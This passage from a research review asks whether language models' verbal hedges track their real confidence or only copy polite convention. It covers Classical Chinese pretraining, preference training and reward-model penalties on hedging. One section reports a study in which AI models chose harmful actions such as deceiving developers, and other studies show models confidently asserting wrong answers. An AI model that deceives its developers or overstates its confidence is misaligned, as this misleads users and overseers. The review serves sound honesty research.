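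I don't put much weight on the difference between models, because scores for individual texts are noisy and the researchers found the relevant texts only by matching words. When they averaged the influence scores instead of counting wins, they got the opposite result: the 13-billion-parameter model appeared to depend more on texts about the topic. They also studied numbers that a model gave on request, so we can't learn much about politeness from their method. But researchers can use it to trace stated confidence to particular training texts, and they could also use it to look for the sources of polite hedges.

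### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

The most direct evidence comes from *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, in which Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language used in China from antiquity until the early 20th century. The corpus had 1.56 billion tokens of histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist scriptures, medical texts and poetry. The researchers removed all English letters and Arabic numerals and gave the model no instruction tuning or preference training, so any hedging could only have come from these texts.

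Classical Chinese suits this question because some of its polite hedges are fixed formulas. In the histories, a minister answering a ruler may begin with 臣愚不知, "this foolish minister does not know", to show deference, and then give a detailed and confident answer. A minister who really didn't know could use the same words, so a model trained to predict the next token has no direct signal of whether the speaker is being polite or admitting ignorance.

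Chen and colleagues first checked whether the model had learned any history. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$PPL = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 31 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. The researchers wrote three sets of 92 prompts. The first set described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi. The second described invented events, such as an emperor sending the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added an invented action to a real event. In one example, the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination, which he really did, and then presented the art of flying.

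| Prompt | Mean perplexity | Ratio to real events |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | 31.3 | 1 |
| Invented event | 74.7 | 2.39 |
| Real event with an invented action | 132.8 | 4.24 |

The differences were highly significant, so real history was more predictable to the model than invented history. The researchers then tested whether the model hedged more on unfamiliar material. They generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted expressions of uncertainty at seven checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. These expressions appeared at an average rate of 8.3% for familiar questions and only 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. During training, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50 on a small set of prompts, while hedging on unfamiliar questions fluctuated between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend.

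Chen and colleagues call this the "humility paradox". They explain that familiar questions resemble exchanges in which officials politely profess ignorance, so the model reproduces that formula, but unfamiliar questions match no such pattern, so the model makes something up. For example, given a prompt in which the explorer Zhang Qian presented the art of flying to the emperor, the model continued with "The Emperor was greatly pleased".

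We would expect this if models learned courteous hedges without learning when people mean them. But the study's evidence for this explanation is much weaker than its evidence for the perplexity result.

The difference in hedging has a p-value of 0.023, but the test treats the seven checkpoints as independent observations. They all come from one training run, so each is largely a continuation of the one before. Saving more checkpoints could have made the p-value smaller without adding much evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result suggestive. Several runs with different random starting points would show whether it is reliable.

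The count of hedges is also crude. The researchers searched for a list of phrases that included the humility formulas but also 不知 ("does not know"), 或曰 ("some say") and 安知 ("how could one know?"). A sentence about a general who did not know that the enemy was near contains 不知 but expresses no doubt. "Some say" may introduce another opinion, and "how could one know?" is often rhetorical. The paper gives no separate count for the humility formulas, so polite professions of ignorance might make up much of the 8.3% or hardly any of it.

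Even if the difference is real, the genre of the continuation could explain it. When the researchers asked what the internet was, the model produced something like an imperial order about manufacturing and naval trials. Orders rarely include admissions of ignorance, whoever writes them. Hedging would then still follow the conventions of a text, but not because of manners. The claim that unfamiliar questions lack a pattern to follow is also doubtful, since one prompt about artificial intelligence used the traditional form "Someone asked... The answer was...".

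A simpler check needs no new training. One could ask the same model the same question twice, once as a minister answering an emperor and once as an emperor answering a minister, and count only the stock phrases of humility. If the deference explanation is right, the minister should profess ignorance more often, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

The perplexity test also has a weakness, because it measures how predictable the prompt is rather than how confident the model is in its answer. A model can give the same answer every time to a strangely worded question and a different answer in every sample to an ordinary one. Some of the difference may also come from how familiar the phrases are, since "Huo Qubing marched out from Longxi" appears 40 times in the corpus and the phrase for conquering the Arab Empire never does. Sampling several answers to each question and checking whether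 they agree would be a better measure.

Finally, the model is tiny by current standards, and the researchers describe it as moderately undertrained. A much larger model might learn to tell a courteous minister from an ignorant one by what each says next. Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely because the other models they tested did not improve with size, but the largest of those had only about 1.6 billion parameters.

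### The English and Japanese comparisons

Those other models were the English GPT-2 family, trained on web pages linked from Reddit, and the Japanese rinna family, trained on Wikipedia and other web text. None had gone through preference training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and counted uncertainty markers in the appropriate language.

| Model | Parameters | Hedging on familiar questions | Hedging on unfamiliar questions |
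|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

None of the English or Japanese differences is statistically significant. GPT-2 XL's hedging barely changed between real and invented history, even though its perplexity was 2.51 times as high for invented history. When asked to complete a sentence about the population of Mars, it gave a figure of 6.6 billion. But the comparison used only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did find slightly more hedging on the unfamiliar questions, as one would want.

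Linguists describe Japanese speakers as frequent hedgers, so the near absence of hedges in the Japanese results is surprising if models absorb national manners. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the style of Wikipedia, which states facts flatly in any language. This is plausible, and it suggests that the genre of the training text matters more than its speakers' manners. But the evidence is thin. There were five questions of each kind, so 0.7% means that one answer out of 150 contained a marker. The two smaller Japanese models also failed to distinguish real from invented history, so the lack of hedges in their answers can't show that they were uncertain but didn't express it.

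In the study by Chen and colleagues, small base models showed no sign of hedging more when the material was unfamiliar, and their rates of hedging were compatible with the genres they learned from. The researchers conclude that the conventions of the training data entirely determine how often a model hedges. That conclusion is too strong, because the three corpora also differ in language, size and the list of markers counted, and the procedure was different for the Classical Chinese model. It also remains unclear whether courtesy in particular is responsible for the rates of hedging.

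### An experiment with matched corpora

To find out whether models learn to hedge from polite writing, researchers would need to train them on corpora that differ only in their hedges. They would leave one corpus unchanged. In a second, they would rewrite polite hedges as plain statements, changing "I think you meant to write" to "You meant to write", but keep every honest expression of doubt. Rewriting is better than deleting whole documents because deletion would also remove facts and topics. In a third corpus, the control, they would remove the same number of hedges regardless of purpose, because removing hedges of any kind may make a model hedge less.

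The models would need the same architecture and training order, and several random starting points. Researchers would then compare how often each model hedges at the same level of internal confidence. If politeness distorts stated confidence, removing polite hedges should reduce hedging mostly when the model is sure, and especially when it corrects somebody or addresses a superior. The remaining hedges should also be a better guide to internal confidence. If hedging fell by the same proportion everywhere, as it might in the control, the model would have learned only an overall rate of hedging.

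It is hard to tell which hedges are polite, because readers can't reliably tell what a writer believed. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding synthetic text about invented people and places to the training data, since they would decide what each writer knows. They could then create two versions of the text, one in which writers who are sure of a fact hedge politely and one in which they state it plainly.

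No one appears to have run this experiment, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for a different question in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant could act as its developers would want or do something harmful, such as deceiving them. The model trained on unaltered text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%.

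After all the models had received the same further training, the one trained with the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So a small part of a corpus can have a lasting effect on how a model behaves. A model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI was worse than the ordinary model at first but better after further training, so an experiment on hedging would need to test models both before and after that training.

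Tice and colleagues did not study hedging, and their synthetic stories described the same choices that appeared in many of the test questions. A polite "I think" scattered through millions of web pages is a much subtler influence. Repeating their design would also take about 20,000 hours on a high-end Nvidia chip for each run. However, they got most of the benefit by adding the stories only in the last 10% of training, so a new study could save computing time by starting from an existing model.

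Testing whether courtesy formulas cause the hedging would be easiest in Classical Chinese. Its humility formulas are fixed strings that a program can find, and deleting "this foolish minister does not know" from the start of an answer doesn't change the answer. Chen and colleagues trained their model in 10.1 hours on a single chip. At that speed, it would take a little over six days to do five runs on the original corpus, five with the formulas removed, and five with an equally common phrase unrelated to doubt removed instead. If the model still hedged more on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones after the formulas were removed, courtesy could not be the explanation.

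## Does training on human preferences keep the hedges or remove them?

A base model hedges about as often as the writers it learned from, but most people use assistants that have usually gone through preference training too. Raters' feelings about hedges can change the wording of these assistants' answers. Training should keep or add polite hedges if raters reward modesty, and remove hedges if raters find them annoying. In removing polite hedges, it may also remove those that express real uncertainty.

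### From a rater's choice to a change in wording

Raters usually compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers typically assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

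Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-unit advantage gives 73%. Developers fit the reward model to match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

When they then train the language model, the usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. That starting point is typically a model that has already had instruction tuning, as *β-DPO* (2024) notes. The ideal solution has a simple form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

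$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Bigl(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Bigr)$$

The starting model gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the trained model gives it $\pi^*$, and $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller $\beta$ increases the effect of the reward.

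Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers contain a hedge, a hedge lowers an answer's reward by one unit, the answers are otherwise equally good, and $\beta = 1$. The hedged answers then have a weight of $0.3 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.11$, and the plain ones keep their weight of 0.7. The hedged share falls to 0.11/0.81, or about 14%.

Even a mild dislike of hedges can have a large effect if $\beta$ is small. The table starts from the same 30% and varies how often raters choose a plain answer over an otherwise identical hedged one.

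| Raters choose the plain answer | Reward cost of hedging | Hedged share at β = 1 | Hedged share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.2 | 26% | 5% |
| 73% of the time | 1.0 | 14% | 0.002% |

Real training stops before it reaches the ideal solution, so these figures show the direction and rough size of the pressure rather than what a given model will do. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. The formula also applies to DPO, because DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

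Training can remove hedges without making the remaining ones less informative. Suppose a model starts with the habits of the invented speakers from earlier, who hedge 80% of the time when in doubt and 20% of the time when sure. If each hedge lowered the reward by one unit at $\beta = 1$, the trained model would hedge about 60% of the time when in doubt and 8% when sure. Training would remove more than half of the unnecessary hedges but only about a quarter of those that expressed real doubt.

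| Cost of a hedge | Chance of doubt after a hedge | Chance of doubt after a plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 10% |
| 1 unit | 75% | 16% |
| 5 units | 87% | 29% |

The few hedges that survive become a more reliable sign of doubt, but readers learn less from a plain answer. With a penalty of five units, the model hedges so rarely that the chance of doubt behind a plain answer is still close to the original 30%. This loss outweighs the gain because readers tend to take plain statements as confident. The calculation also assumes that raters dislike all hedges equally, but they might well mind a "perhaps" less in a tactful correction than in an answer about a capital city.

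### Models before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage of training at which models become overconfident. They compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and one with preference training. They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions, which had gone through both kinds of further training. The models answered multiple-choice questions under 49 differently worded instructions, 40 of which asked them to express how certain they were.

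The base and instruction-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the models with preference training did the opposite. The GPT-3 comparison includes a model with instruction tuning alone, which suggests the change happened during preference training. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the pattern had exceptions even then. Of the nine publicly available models tested, six used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, but two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, leaned towards weakeners. When the instructions didn't ask the models to express certainty or reasoning, only about 5% of answers contained a strengthener or a weakener.

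Instruction data could still have contributed to the change, since a model trained on answers that sound certain will learn to sound that way. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in all but Tülu 3.

These counts are hard to interpret, though. In every dataset but Aya, the largest group of markers was the one the researchers classed as neutral or ambiguous, such as "can". Their list of strengtheners includes "will", "must", "should", "fact" and even "likely", so a recipe instruction such as "the dough must rest for an hour" would count as an expression of certainty. Their list of weakeners is just as broad and includes "could", "may" and "I mean". The counts therefore show that instruction datasets differ, but they are weak evidence that the example answers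 are overconfident.

### Do raters dislike hedges or like certainty?

If preference training causes the change, the reward should show signs of it. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project by giving it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" and replies that contained only an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

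In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 between plain openings and weakeners means raters would prefer the plain opening more than 99% of the time. Training with $\beta = 1$ would cut a 30% share of hedged answers to about 0.1%. But the replies broke off before giving an answer, and a reward model that learned from complete responses may score such fragments oddly.

The scores also help explain why models with preference training used so many strengtheners even though strengtheners scored well below plain statements. Most of the instructions called for a marker, and strengtheners lost less reward than weakeners. With these scores and $\beta = 1$, a model that started with one strengthener for every two weakeners would end up with about seven strengtheners for every weakener, while using both less often than before.

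Zhou and colleagues also examined four preference datasets used to train the reward model and found a much milder bias. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

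The raters disliked hedges but did not favour strengtheners; they preferred answers with no comment on certainty. This matters for the hypothesis about politeness because it means the raters did not want models to boast.

These counts also don't prove that raters rejected answers because of the hedges. Answers that include "I'm not sure" may also have been worse, and raters may have rejected them for that reason. To rule this out, researchers have to hold the answer fixed and change only how confident it sounds.

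*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment with outputs that varied in assertiveness. Raters preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also skewed their judgments about errors. This seems to conflict with the finding that raters didn't favour strengtheners, but a plain statement such as "The treaty was signed in 1848" is already fully assertive without "I'm certain".

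*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay, argues that raters reward confident fluency and penalize restraint. The evidence supports the claim about restraint, but it supports the claim about confidence only if confidence means making plain statements rather than adding strengtheners such as "certainly".

### Newer reward models penalize hedges more

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this problem, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", using four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

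A good reward model should prefer a right answer to a wrong one even if the right one is hedged. Hedging the right answer made the five reward models choose it over a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the old OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four newer ones. The difference may be partly because the old model was already close to guessing on some of these questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

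Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. On school mathematics problems, it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in fewer than 1% of cases, although the hedged answer was more honest.

A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI did better on a set of questions with especially plausible wrong options. It scored hedged wrong answers above plain ones 62.6% of the time. For right answers, it scored the plain version higher in about 85% of cases when it could identify the right answer, and in about 24% when it couldn't. This is roughly how a reward for honest hedging should work, so learning from preferences doesn't inevitably produce a penalty on hedges. Fein and colleagues also removed most of the penalty by adjusting the reward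 models' internal representations.

They did not train language models with these rewards, so their results show which wording the rewards favor but not how training on them would change what models write. Other parts of training could increase the pressure on wording. Hedges make answers longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests that penalizing long answers also removes hedges, but this prediction is untested.

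A larger gap is that these experiments tested hedges that express doubt about a factual answer, such as "I'm not entirely sure." They did not test polite hedges, such as the "I think" in "I think you meant to write...", where the writer is sure and is being kind. If raters prefer corrections softened in this way, preference training could remove honest hedges from factual answers while keeping polite ones in feedback and advice. That would be worse for the reader than a general loss of hedges, because the remaining ones would mostly express politeness rather than doubt.

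Researchers could test whether raters prefer hedges to other forms of politeness by having them compare blunt and tactful versions of the same correction. Some tactful versions would hedge ("you may have the date wrong"), while others would be courteous without expressing doubt ("thanks for checking, but the date is wrong"). If raters like the courteous versions as much as the hedged ones, a model could be polite without obscuring how confident it is.

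### Better numbers from models with worse probabilities

Early research on numerical confidence is more favourable to models with preference training. Researchers already suspected that such training worsened the calibration of a model's token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report as one source of this concern, and they found that preference training generally had this effect on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

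The reward formula suggests why. Suppose the starting model gives 60% to one date and 40% to another, and the reward for the first is one unit higher. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the first date 80%, although it has learned nothing new about history. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. As expected, the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Because the three versions share an origin, differences between them are easier to attribute to training than differences between unrelated models.

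Tian and colleagues then tested whether such models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. They used ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the LLaMA-2 chat model, with trivia (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). To estimate internal confidence, they sampled ten answers and took the share that agreed with the most common one. They also prompted each model for its best guess with a probability, or for four guesses with a probability for each. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better.

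| Model and questions | Sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

GPT-4's stated numbers were better calibrated than its sampled answers throughout, and listing several guesses improved calibration a lot on the harder questions. Claude 1's single guesses, however, were less well calibrated than its samples on two of the three sets. GPT-4 was also asked to choose from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which the researchers converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. These phrases were also better calibrated than its samples.

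This is compatible with the finding that preference training discourages hedges. Tian and colleagues asked for a confidence rating, whereas a reader usually sees only the hedges a model includes unprompted. Training could remove those hedges because raters dislike them and still leave the model able to give sensible confidence ratings when asked.

A habit of modesty could improve calibration simply by cancelling out overconfidence, without making the stated numbers more faithful. Measuring how well a model's confidence ranks its answers can help tell modesty from self-knowledge. Tian and colleagues calculated how accurate each model would be if it answered only the questions it was surest of, averaged over all possible cut-offs. For GPT-4 with one guess, this score barely changed on trivia (0.950 for samples, 0.937 for stated numbers) and rose slightly on science (0.820 to 0.843). On those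 questions, most of the gain in calibration seems to have come from a better overall level of confidence. On questions about misconceptions, the score rose from 0.462 to 0.622, so there the stated numbers contained extra information.

### What thirty newer models show

The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues tested far more models than Tian and colleagues did, with less encouraging results. It covered 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on eight classification tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence averaged 0.287 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in the base models, a highly significant difference. The average gap between stated and internal confidence was also slightly larger in the tuned models (0.271 against 0.241).

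Stated confidence correlated only weakly with internal confidence across questions. The correlation averaged 0.172 in tuned models and 0.118 in base models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Tuned models stated higher confidence than base models, whereas tuning should have lowered stated confidence if it had taught models to hedge out of modesty.

The tuned models' internal confidence rose even more. They gave their chosen answer an average probability of about 0.88, compared with just under 0.6 for base models. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the tuned models' probabilities was about 0.29, almost the same as for their stated scores. Much of what looks like overconfident wording therefore comes from overconfident probabilities, and training raters to accept hedges would not fix those.

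The comparison has some weaknesses. The base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores between 4 and 6 out of 10, while the tuned models saw a single example score of 2. Models can shift their own scores towards the examples they see, although here that should have made the tuned models sound less confident. The tuned models were also slightly less accurate, which would raise their ECE even if they stated the same confidence. Since "instruction-tuned" covers everything developers did after pretraining, we can't tell from the study how much of the difference comes from preference training.

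Zhang and colleagues also put short remarks before the questions to see whether a user's attitude changed the confidence that models expressed. Some remarks were critical ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some were approving, and some were irrelevant, including one about a conversation with a toaster. They tested three models, which appear from their names to be base models.

| Remark before the question | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
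|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks all raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their internal confidence. The models sounded slightly surer after criticism, whereas a deferential person would probably sound less sure. Irrelevant remarks had about the same effect as criticism. Approval had the largest effect, so social factors may explain part of the change, but most of it seems to come from having any extra text before the question. Asking the models to make their scores reflect their internal probabilities had no significant effect.

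### Pressures that have nothing to do with manners

Some of this overconfidence might have arisen even if raters had no opinion about hedges. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, traces one cause to how reinforcement learning updates a model. When a response receives a positive reward, training raises the probability of the tokens in that response. Because the model produces likely tokens most often, this tends to make them even more likely.

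Raising a token's probability in one context also tends to raise it in others, because models often represent different contexts similarly. A model represents each context as a long list of numbers, and Tomihari found that the average cosine similarity between these lists was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another (1 would mean they point in the same direction). In the experiments, the models' predictions became more concentrated as training went on. A model affected in this way could drop its hedges and still be faithful, because its internal confidence would have risen too.

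The way developers grade models is another possible cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most evaluations are like exams with no penalty for guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right can expect 0.2 points from a guess and none from saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Developers who choose training methods by such scores will end up with models that guess, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding new tests for false statements.

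Partial credit for uncertainty may not solve the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes only one of the benchmarks it compares, WildBench, as giving some credit for uncertainty. WildBench scores responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but its scoring guide still suggests a lower mark for "I don't know" than for a fair response with minor fabrications.

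This argument is a better explanation of why models rarely decline to answer than of why they rarely hedge. A grader who checks only for the right date gives "perhaps 1961" the same mark as "1961", so accuracy-only grading would discourage "I don't know" but not "perhaps". The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to right answers because they opened with "I'm not entirely sure". Accuracy-only grading can't account for that penalty, so a dislike of hedges in the preference data remains the more likely explanation.

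## Do a model's hedges follow its own uncertainty?

Preference training discourages hedges but doesn't remove all of them. A remaining "I think" helps the reader only if the model writes it more often when it is uncertain. Hedges that models add without being asked are worth checking first, because those are the ones most users see.

Models rarely hedged in 2023. Only about 5% of the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected with a plain request contained an epistemic marker. Yona and colleagues (2024), who devised the faithfulness score, asked five GPT and Gemini models factual questions, some about obscure people and works (a set called PopQA) and some that real users had typed. The models stated every answer decisively, with no hedges, even though they sometimes contradicted themselves when they answered the same question again. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, on a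 scale where a model that asserts everything scores 0.5.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

Newer models hedge more. In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues collected answers from five models with public weights: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. They asked 142 factual questions in full, then again without the detail that identifies the subject. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model can only guess the answer to the shortened question, so it should ask for the missing detail or say that it is guessing.

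The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% of the answers to the full questions. Two raters then coded the wording of each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or something in between. The middle category included both plain statements and weak hedges such as "likely", so an answer counted as unhedged may still contain a weak hedge.

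| Version of the question | Wrong answers with a hedge | Correct answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Incomplete | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| Both together | 24.7% | 11.1% |

The models hedged more than twice as often when they were wrong as when they were right, and hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Their hedges therefore carry some information. But 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron.

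AUROC, the chance that the wording ranks a right answer above a wrong one, was 0.56. For a signal that is either present or absent, it depends only on how often the signal appears in each group:

$$AUROC = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

Here $h$ is the share of answers with a hedge. The overall figures give an AUROC of 0.57, very close to the result for the three-level code. If the models had never hedged a correct answer but had hedged wrong ones as often as they did, AUROC would rise only to 0.62. If they had instead hedged every wrong answer and still hedged 11.1% of correct ones, it would reach 0.94. The low AUROC therefore comes mostly from missing hedges on wrong answers, whereas politeness would probably add unnecessary hedges.

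Models hedged their wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than their wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated which subject the model had assumed.

Sadi and colleagues' raters had marked many requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. Before counting, the researchers used an AI-assisted review to reclassify 247 replies as clarification requests or refusals. "I'm not sure" in a clarification request expresses uncertainty about the question, so leaving these replies among the wrong answers would probably have made the models look better at flagging their mistakes.

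The study also compares hedges with correctness, not with the models' internal confidence. The service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, and the researchers didn't run a planned test of whether the models gave the same answers when asked again. About a quarter of the questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, so some of the unhedged errors may have reflected real confidence. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

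### Asking for hedges

A model might have a usable sense of its own uncertainty but not mention it unless asked. When Zhou and colleagues told their nine models to express certainty, about 65% of answers contained a marker. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32% of the time, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The confident answers were right more often, but nearly half of them were wrong.

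Yona and colleagues had less success. Their best result came from telling Gemini Ultra to hedge when uncertain, which raised its faithfulness on PopQA from 0.54 to 0.70. Most other combinations of model and prompt stayed below 0.6. The models still hedged some answers they gave consistently and asserted some they gave inconsistently.

More recent models respond better to the same request. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences to turn wording into a confidence score. They then used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, to compare plain requests with requests that told the model to hedge when unsure.

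| Model | AUROC, plain request | AUROC, asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Some of the improvement may come from models declining to answer, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence. Even so, the default wording of several models left out information they had about their own reliability. GPT-5 barely improved when asked to hedge, but its AUROC was 0.72 when it gave a numerical confidence. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges, by contrast, were far more informative than its numbers (AUROC 0.82 against 0.49).

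The clearest evidence that a model's stronger hedges can mark less accurate claims comes from *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicts between a model's own knowledge and a document it is given. A Qwen model's claims were right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". For a Llama model, the figures were 70.9%, 51.2% and 30.0%. However, the Qwen model used no such words in 67% of its answers, and those were right 58.7% of the time. Both models were tested in a question-answering system built for the study, so they may hedge differently in ordinary chat.

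### Could a model have its own code?

These comparisons assume that "possibly" ought to mean to a model roughly what it means to a person. A model might instead use the word in its own way but consistently, say for answers it would repeat 90% of the time. A reader could learn such a code. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for one by defining a marker's internal confidence, or MIC, as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses that marker:

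$$MIC(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E} \text{conf}(s)$$

Here $E$ is the marker and $S$ is the number of sentences $s$ that contain it. The researchers estimated $\text{conf}(s)$ much as Yona and colleagues did, from contradictions among 20 repeated responses, but counted an unclear case as half a contradiction.

Suppose a model uses "possibly" in three sentences. Of the 20 responses compared with the first sentence, 8 contradict it and 2 are unclear. Each unclear response counts as half a contradiction, so the model's confidence is 1 − 9/20 = 0.55. The second sentence has 12 contradictions and the third has 9, which gives 0.40 and 0.55. The average is 0.50, the value the researchers found for "possibly" when Qwen3-32B answered PopQA questions. The counts in this example are invented, and the researchers required at least ten uses of a marker rather than three.

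They repeated this for 13 models and 11 datasets. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-32B. In HaluEval, the task is to judge whether a given response contains a fabrication. SelfAware mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and SciQ covers science.

| Marker | PopQA | HaluEval | SelfAware | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
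| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

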